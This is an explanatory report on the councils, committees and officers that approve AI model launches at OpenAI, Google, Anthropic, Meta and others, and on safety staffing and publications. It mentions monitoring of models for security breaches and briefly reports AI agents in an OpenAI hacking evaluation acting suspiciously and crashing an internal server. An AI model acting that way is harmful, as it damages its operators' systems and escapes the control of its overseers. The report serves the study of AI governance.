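The evidence about a new model comes from several teams and is usually mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on subjects including robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability and preparedness. Astra was better than its predecessor at hacking and at respecting restrictions, but it was harder to monitor. The experts behind each finding can explain their own part, but none of them can say whether the model is an acceptable product overall.

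Companies set up councils and committees to turn these findings into one recommendation and decide whether to follow it. The same people don't always do both.

### Four kinds of body

The easiest way to classify these bodies is to ask what happens if one of them objects to a launch.

| Kind of body | Who is on it | What happens if it objects? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group | Usually senior staff | Executives can launch anyway | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
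| Approval forum | Usually senior staff | The launch waits until the forum agrees | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
| Board committee | Company or foundation directors | It can overrule the executives, if its powers extend that far | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Accountable officer | One named executive | The launch stops unless the rules let someone else overrule the officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |

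The names of these bodies are also a poor guide to their powers. Google's AGI Futures Council includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it only makes recommendations, so it is an advisory group. One body can also have different powers over different questions, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, to bring together expertise from across the company. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the current rules. The chief executive or a designee appoints members to renewable one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

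OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. In April 2025, a company spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was in effect running all of OpenAI's safety governance, including deciding which protections a model needs.

The group works mainly from two documents. The first, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. After reading it, the group can:

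- conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards
- conclude that it hasn't, and recommend no further action
- ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

In the second document, the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with protections, and present evidence that the protections work. They also estimate the remaining risk and note weaknesses in the evidence. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger protections or a different kind of release. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create and can ask independent experts for their opinions.

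The group can only make a recommendation about the launch itself. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a launch by failing to reach a view.

The group has more power over two earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which helps determine which dangers staff test for. It also makes the final decision when people disagree about whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework doesn't need either report.

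In May 2026, OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new framework keeps the Safety Advisory Group's advisory role and refers readers to the older framework for how OpenAI makes decisions. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for EU purposes. The group and several executives can propose changes to the new framework, but the legal department runs the process.

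OpenAI also planned an advisory group on cyber risk, called the Frontier Risk Council. It would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with the company's own teams, according to a short Bloomberg item from December 2025 (Coulton, 2025).

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 from both directors and staff. Its members included chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of preparedness, alignment and security. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, so some members were advising on their own work.

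In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

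OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the committee under the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not the board of the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company, and the two boards have nearly the same directors, but Kolter sits only on the Foundation's. Fortune (2025) reported that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, he can attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

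The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that was critical of the restructuring, set out these powers in a review of how OpenAI has kept its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Preparedness Framework is older than the restructuring and understates these powers. Under the framework, the committee reviews decisions and the full board may reverse them.

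In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but in that role he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. He will observe the company's board without a vote, so he seems to be the second Foundation director, after Kolter, without a seat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October 2026.

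The committee's members all work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. Without such staff, the committee would have to rely largely on what the company's employees prepare for it.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft used to share another body, the Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated the model.

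Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described this in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Campbell joined the company in 2021 and left in 2024, after it disbanded her team. She told a federal court in Oakland, California, that the model itself posed minimal risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her account appears in a summary by the news aggregator NeuronFeed, which also says the incident was among the concerns that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

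The summary doesn't explain how the launch got past the board. Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a test in one country didn't need a review, or may not have known about the rule, or may have ignored it. These failures call for different remedies. A clearer definition of "deployment" would fix the first but not the third.

A further difficulty for a body shared by two companies is that it can review only launches it knows about, and in this case one company trained the model and the other released it.

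### Google's councils and its launch forum

Google approves models and products separately. It says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products that use the models go through other checks, including central reviews by risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application. A new Gemini model and a new feature in the Gemini app may therefore need approval from different people.

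Google's Frontier Safety Framework also requires staff to write a safety case for models with critical capabilities, which an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve before the model becomes generally available. This description comes from ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking service that captured the document in September 2026. The summary doesn't name the body, but it is probably the Launch Review forum, at least for most models. The requirement applies to general availability, so a release to a small group of testers might not need the same approval.

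The other three bodies are advisory. The AGI Futures Council, which brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Its remit includes technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and how to spread the benefits of AI, which is much broader than deciding whether a particular model is ready.

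Two councils at Google DeepMind are closer to the research. In April 2025, co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks and recommended safety measures. It worked with the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director of responsibility Helen King.

According to Dragan and colleagues, the Responsibility and Safety Council judged research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. It could therefore consider work far from launch, such as a partnership with another organisation. They described it as a review group that advised research and product teams, which leaves open whether it could refuse a project.

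The documents that each body receives are mostly unknown. The body that approves a model with critical capabilities receives a safety case. The Responsibility and Safety Council must have received some description of the projects it judged, but Google has published much less about those descriptions than OpenAI has about its two reports.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive responsible for making sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in October 2024.

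Under the version of the policy Anthropic published that month, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and, if the model needed stronger protections, another on its safeguards. Both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decided whether to go ahead. Before the company went ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The launch did not require approval from either body.

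The documents are similar to OpenAI's, but the procedure differs. At OpenAI, a committee advises the chief executive. At Anthropic, under these rules, the chief executive shared the decision with a second named officer, who was also responsible for allocating resources to the policy and interpreting it when its meaning was unclear. This makes it easier to know whom to ask about a bad decision, but it also makes a great deal depend on the judgement of one officer, who in this case was a co-founder.

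The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now assesses several models together in its Risk Reports, so some of these steps may have changed.

Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously. The company also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Under the 2024 rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer handled reports of violations and had to tell the board about any that created a material risk.

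### Astra's path to release

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how much of the process an outsider can follow. The table compares the steps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with what the company announced in August and September 2026.

| Step in the framework | What OpenAI announced about Astra |
|---|---|
| Staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report | Several days of internal evaluations, together with experts' assessments, showed a large advance in hacking |
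| The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence | On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level; by 1 September it had confirmed it |
| A Critical model must have safeguards during development | OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security controls |
| Staff send the group a Safeguards Report, and the group makes a recommendation | On 1 September, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
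| The chief executive or designee decides | OpenAI released the model on 3 September |
| The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can intervene | Nothing |

OpenAI's announcements of 7 and 18 August and 1 and 3 September fit the order of the steps quite well, but OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. TNW noted that OpenAI hadn't said who made the August decision. Both bodies may have done exactly what the rules require, but the announcements don't show whether they did.

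OpenAI departed from its written framework in one respect when Astra approached the Critical level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. It contained no such safeguards at the time, because OpenAI had expected to add them before any model got that far. OpenAI instead wrote new controls in August and let work that met them continue. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for improvising these controls.

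OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the paused tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation tasks were still waiting.

The same announcement gave some authority to staff well below committee level. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. No committee could meet that quickly, so the company has to decide in advance what to do and leave staff to carry it out.

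The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Under the framework, the chief executive is responsible for funding safeguards, so neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the on-call teams can commit that money themselves.

Later in September, OpenAI also decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive could have made that decision with or without the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the Safety and Security Committee could have imposed it.

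### Which of these bodies still exist?

The public evidence for some of these bodies is fairly old. OpenAI and Google both reorganised safety work in 2026, and companies seldom announce that a committee has stopped meeting.

| Body | Evidence that it exists | What is unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | OpenAI's rules of May 2026 give it a role | Its current chair and members, and whether the summer reorganisation affected it |
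| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Christiano joined in September 2026, with Kolter still in the chair | Whether D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members |
| Frontier Risk Council (OpenAI) | OpenAI announced it in December 2025 | Whether it has met, and who belongs to it |
| Deployment Safety Board (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Campbell described its past work in court | Who its members were, and when it ended |
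| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Google described it in February 2026 | Its chair and members |
| AGI Futures Council (Google) | Google described it in February 2026 | Which managers and directors belong to it |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Google DeepMind described it in April 2025 | Whether it still exists |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Google DeepMind described it in April 2025 | Whether it still exists |
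| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | The October 2024 policy sets out the role | Who holds it now, and how the 2026 policy changed it |

The status of the two older Google councils is the least certain. When Google described its governance forums in February 2026, it listed the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council but not the two older councils. They may have continued without being mentioned, or the newer bodies may have taken over their work. Google's plan to move DeepMind's responsibility group to global affairs makes the Responsibility and Safety Council's status even harder to judge.

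OpenAI's reorganisation seems to have changed who prepares the evidence more than who receives it. The company told TNW in August that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. These leaders presumably now supply much of what goes into a Capabilities Report. The May 2026 rules mention a Head of Preparedness, but Dylan Scandinaro, who had that job, has moved to other work, and it is unclear whether anyone has replaced him.

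### Minutes, votes and recommendations

None of these bodies appears to publish minutes or records of votes. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations don't seem to be public either, although OpenAI promises in its framework to explain its reasoning when it releases a major model. It may shorten or redact that explanation to protect safety or its intellectual property. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But a former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and who was working on it.

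The clearest evidence of a committee using its powers came out in the same lawsuit as the GPT-4 case. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He also said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony as encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why the committee wanted them delayed.

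The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee that can delay a launch by asking for more data rarely needs to refuse it, so a count of formal requests will understate its influence. The count also doesn't show how often the committee saw a problem and let the launch proceed.

Even the extent of the committee's authority is partly secret. It has a right of approval over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what that phrase covers. The Foundation's board set out the committee's powers in an unpublished resolution. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and to disclose in its first annual mission report, due in autumn 2026, when the committee has delayed or stopped a model.

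The attack on Hugging Face shows why bringing the functions together matters for more than launches. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

The company made these important safety decisions while testing an unreleased model. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs in time to stop the tests.

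## How many people work in each function, and what do they publish?

No frontier developer seems to publish a count of its safety staff by function. The most useful figure for a large company is about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees that work, gave this figure in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) covered the trial live for The Verge, and Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reproduces Field's short post on the testimony.

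Kolter also listed the groups involved. Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations, and Preparedness works on the Preparedness Framework. The alignment team helps train the models, Model Policy develops the Model Spec, and other teams focus on investigations. The count of 200 therefore seems to include some trust and safety work as well as research.

The post doesn't break the number down by team or state whether it includes contractors and people who work on safety only part of the time. Kolter, a director, was under oath and sees a lot of internal information, so his figure deserves more trust than an outsider's estimate, though it is a round number and not a count from personnel records.

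### Other counts with a known source

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, has surveyed the companies on which of their teams focus mainly on technical safety research and roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers each team has. Each person counts once, under their main team. This count leaves out most investigators and policy staff, so OpenAI's answer would probably be lower than Kolter's figure of 200.

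OpenAI has taken part in three of these surveys without giving a headcount. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it wrote in July 2025 only that it had multiple teams. A year later, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it listed eight subteams and projects, including preparedness, mechanistic interpretability and work against scheming. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving headcounts.

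Only xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, have answered with figures. Z.ai called its figure confidential in July 2025 but gave one that December in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The table lists both companies' figures alongside the counts for OpenAI and Google.

| Developer | Date | Number | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, Model Policy and investigations |
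| Google DeepMind | August 2026 | About 90 | The responsibility group only, not the alignment team |
| Z.ai | July 2026 | More than 10 | Technical staff in its Safety Center |
| Z.ai | December 2025 | 20 to 30 | Technical staff in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Three people in AI safety engineering and one in product safety |

Z.ai's two figures for safety staff cover different teams, so the drop by half between them may not mean the company cut staff. The earlier figure includes post-training, where some staff probably spend most of their time making the model more useful. The figure for xAI is more than a year old, and the company didn't answer the 2026 survey.

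A count for OpenAI that is still cited dates from August 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's "AGI safety" researchers had left. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* reports that about 14 had left and 16 remained, so there had been about 30. The numbers came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of the researchers.

Fortune was describing people who researched how to keep a future, more powerful AI from causing a catastrophe. Tech.co called them the Superalignment team, the name of a specific OpenAI group. Under either description, the count leaves out many of the people Kolter included, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200 in less than two years.

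### Estimates that don't hold up

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Within days, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) restated this more strongly, saying they would all fit "easily".

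Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that about 373 people, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, work in safety roles. Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role.

The total is also hard to reconcile with other numbers. Mentat puts OpenAI's share at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If the estimate included Google's responsibility group of about 90, only 80 or so would remain for DeepMind's alignment team and every safety team at Anthropic, which seems too low. Olson may have used a narrower definition for those two companies than for OpenAI, in which case the 3.4% combines counts of different things.

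Two other estimates have less behind them:

- Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers* (2026) gives a figure of 650. The site's own check found that the cited source said OpenAI had not disclosed the number. The source did mention about 1,000 employees who received retention bonuses, but they worked in applied engineering and scaling as well as safety.
- A table from the EA Crux Project gives OpenAI 30 to 50 safety staff, or about 5–10% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 500 to 600 employees, when OpenAI had several thousand by early 2026. It puts Anthropic's 50 to 100 or more at about 20%, which implies a company of a few hundred people. Even if these numbers were once right, they describe much smaller companies.

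Rough headcounts of safety staff circulate mainly because the companies haven't published better ones. People comparing companies repeat numbers they find on websites, usually without the date or definition. Others estimate staff numbers from published research, which misses anyone whose job doesn't involve publishing.

### OpenAI's safety share under three definitions

OpenAI is the only large developer with a sourced number for most of its safety staff. The calculation is simple:

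safety share = safety staff ÷ all staff

Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If the second-hand figure of 4,500 is right, Kolter's 200 people would be roughly 4.4% of the company.

No public source divides the 200 by function, so this table uses an assumed split of 60 people in alignment and interpretability, 60 in frontier risk and red teaming, and 80 in safeguards, model policy and investigations. Another assumption is that OpenAI has 50 people in public policy and related work whom Kolter didn't count.

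| Definition | Who it includes | Number of people | Share of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment and interpretability | 60 (assumed) | 1.3% |
| Middle | The same, plus frontier risk and red teams | 120 (assumed) | 2.7% |
| Broad | The same, plus trust and safety and policy | 250 (Kolter's 200, plus an assumed 50) | 5.6% |

For the same company and staff, the broad share is more than four times the narrow one. The narrow share also depends on how staff are split between functions. If alignment and interpretability had 100 people instead of 60, it would be 2.2%.

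Classifying staff is also difficult. OpenAI's cyber and biosafety red teamers work in Intelligence and Investigations, so sorting staff by team name would put them under trust and safety and leave them out of the middle definition.

The share depends on the date because OpenAI is growing. If it hired at a steady rate towards 8,000 employees, it had about 5,200 by mid-May, and Kolter's 200 were just under 4% of them. The same 200 would be 2.5% of 8,000.

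Anthropic has grown even faster. It had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*) and more than 5,000 by late November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Fortune). No sourced count of its safety staff exists, but a team that stayed at 200 people would have gone from 10% of the company to 4%.

Headcount also leaves out the computing power that companies now use to automate some of this work. A company that automates its red teaming, as OpenAI has begun to do with GPT-Red, could do more of it with fewer people.

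### Professional backgrounds

A total also combines very different jobs. OpenAI has advertised for alignment staff with research experience and machine-learning skill, and for biosafety red teamers with years of technical work on weapons risks. In its advertisement for a head of preparedness, it put much more weight on getting other departments to cooperate. At Anthropic, threat-intelligence specialists work in Safeguards, economists work in the Anthropic Institute, and a former White House official works in public policy.

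People in different safety functions can't easily replace one another. If a company has nobody who can judge whether a model's virology advice is dangerous, hiring ten more alignment researchers would not fill that gap. A small team with the right experts may therefore be better prepared for a particular risk than a large one without them.

Job advertisements describe the people a company wants, who may differ from those it hires, and they leave out some things that matter. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also came from effective altruism, whose followers try to use their money and careers to help others as much as possible. Former employees and others told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. If so, a new hire in sales or product engineering may be less likely than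 an early employee to raise a safety concern, and a count of safety staff would not show that change.

### What outsiders get to read

Alignment and interpretability researchers publish papers and blog posts. Frontier-risk staff and red teams contribute sections of system cards, while trust and safety staff provide enforcement figures and accounts of selected cases. Most other documents stay inside the companies, including Microsoft's impact assessments and the reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives.

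System cards report real tests, but the company decides what to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it publishes excerpts from outside testers' reports by agreement with them, and has the final say on the content. Testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. METR published its own report on GPT-5 and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes short summaries of outside tests and also has the final say on their content.

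The length of a document also affects how much it discloses. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. Someone who read only the card would have assumed that the tested and released versions were identical. The company said that its full Frontier Safety Framework reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, contain more detail.

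Anthropic's employees can read more than the public can. Under the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with many employees and unredacted plans for reducing frontier risks with all full-time staff. The difference between the redacted and unredacted versions can affect a reader's conclusions, as it did when METR reviewed the August Risk Report.

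### Counting safety papers

The Future of Life Institute also counts companies' research papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled most of the list, and the Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work on interpretability, supervising stronger models, unlearning and dangerous-capability evaluations, but excludes model cards, papers on hallucinations and research that mainly improves capabilities.

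| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The Institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or the French developer Mistral.

These paper counts don't measure how much safety work a company does. OpenAI had nine papers in 2025 and about 200 safety staff a few months later, so most of those people must produce something else. Google DeepMind's count fell between 2023 and 2025, but its alignment team has been putting more effort into changing Gemini, which may improve safety without leading to a paper. The Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D, even though OpenAI had a shorter list of papers. Papers were only one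 of four things the reviewers considered for that grade.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of published research that concerns safety, rather than the number of papers. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, up to 2025. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, how likely each one was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then estimated how the share of safety titles had changed at each company.

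The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Anthropic's share could have fallen even though its safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 in the Institute's table, if its posts about products and other subjects increased faster. Finke also suggests that the safety share of Anthropic's research may not have changed, and that the product side of the company just posted more.

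Commenters found more serious problems. Much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on its Alignment Science blog, which Finke's program didn't read. DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share even if the people working on Gemini put as much effort into safety as their competitors do. Companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of their published research can be much higher than its share of all their research.

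Finke acknowledges that a blog post and a paper represent different amounts of work, and that the margins of uncertainty for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The falling trend at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the company does proportionally less safety research. A better test would compare the staff and computing power used for safety and for capabilities, but the companies don't publish those figures.

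### Why publication counts favour researchers

Anthropic's research page shows how many posts each team has. In autumn 2026, Alignment had 51, the Frontier Red Team 38, Interpretability 35 and Societal Impacts 25. If post counts reflected effort, about a third of Anthropic's safety work would be alignment and nearly a quarter interpretability.

Trust and safety would not appear, because the page has no entry for Safeguards, even though Anthropic named Safeguards among its safety research teams in its response to the Institute's survey. Safeguards' researchers have published papers on classifiers, but most of Safeguards' work is making decisions about accounts and requests, such as appeals against bans, which doesn't produce publications.

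Researchers also have more reason to publish than investigators or red teams do. Other scientists can check and build on their results, and a good paper helps them find their next job. An investigator who published exactly how the company detects weapons developers would help future ones avoid detection. A red team should ideally wait until a flaw is fixed before describing it, but by then the product may have changed and few people will want to read about it.

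## Who does this work at developers that publish little about their safety teams?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose more about their safety staff than most of their competitors. Meta and Amazon have published their rules and some test results. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has also published rules, but former employees say it did little safety work. Outsiders know less about the French developer Mistral and the leading Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance.

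### Meta and Amazon

Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in 2023. The staff who assess its most capable models now work in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds them. In April 2026, Meta announced a new version of its frontier safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It makes the Chief AI Officer accountable for overseeing all of the work and the Director of Alignment and Risk accountable for carrying it out.

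Staff first predict what a new model will be able to do and choose a "reference class" of comparable models to measure it against. They then test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and the two executives assign it a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. Once those are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. Either executive can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. But another passage of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably can't launch a model alone.

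Meta's Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. In August 2025 he also led TBD Lab, the unit developing Meta's Llama models. If he still has both jobs, he manages the people who build the models he approves. Meta has other checks, including a mandatory risk review for new launches, an internal governance team and its board. It describes these as "lines of defense". In 2022, Schuett saw no public sign that AI companies used this scheme.

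The framework gives the director's title but not a name. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model released that April, lists its authors as the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team, with Summer Yue as the contact. One Meta team therefore does three kinds of work that OpenAI divides among several teams. Meta is also adding security staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was hiring three of the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that secures AI agents.

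Meta has promised to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, and a model spec describing how its models should behave. It also plans to assess the risks of using its models internally and, where appropriate, give the authorities a summary.

At Amazon, a team called Nova Responsible AI tests the company's Nova models for severe risks. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) cover the same areas for a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite. Most companies would call this frontier-risk work, though the team's name suggests studies of fairness and privacy.

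The tests apply Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, in which the company commits not to deploy models above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Amazon also has red teams. In its answers to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it says it uses manual and automated attacks on its models and works with specialist firms and academics on subjects such as biological weapons.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, and safety work without a safety team

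A company can do safety work without a dedicated safety team. The people who assemble the training data can leave out dangerous material, and post-training engineers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Security engineers can protect the model's weights, and lawyers can write the safety framework that a law requires.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, is a good example. As Moonshot increased the model's post-training, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises what the company did next:

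1. Staff traced the ability to two sources. The general training data contained security material, and the reinforcement learning included security tasks.
2. They removed security-related data from both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.
3. They compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. It received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts.

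The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

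General skill at coding probably accounts for much of the rest, and Moonshot could hardly remove that without ruining the product.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the removal put K3.1 Pro below an open rival it would otherwise have beaten. Maier finds the argument serious but points out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because Moonshot used an internal benchmark.

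Moonshot's work is best described as frontier-risk work that training staff partly carried out. Measuring the model's hacking ability and deciding that it was too high for release is frontier-risk assessment. Removing the data is a safeguard, and the people who run the training are best placed to do it. The harm is misuse, which might suggest trust and safety, but no customers were involved. The work happened during training, like much of alignment research, but it reduced what the model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. A count of people with "safety" in their job titles could miss all of the training staff involved.

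### Content rules and severe risks in China

Chinese law gives companies a strong reason to employ people for content compliance. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is responsible for what the chatbot generates. Forbidden content includes incitement to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. If the model produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

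Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Staff have to write and update both sets of questions, check the training data and maintain lists of forbidden keywords. Much of this work resembles what model-policy and trust and safety staff do at American companies, except that the Chinese government decides many of the forbidden subjects.

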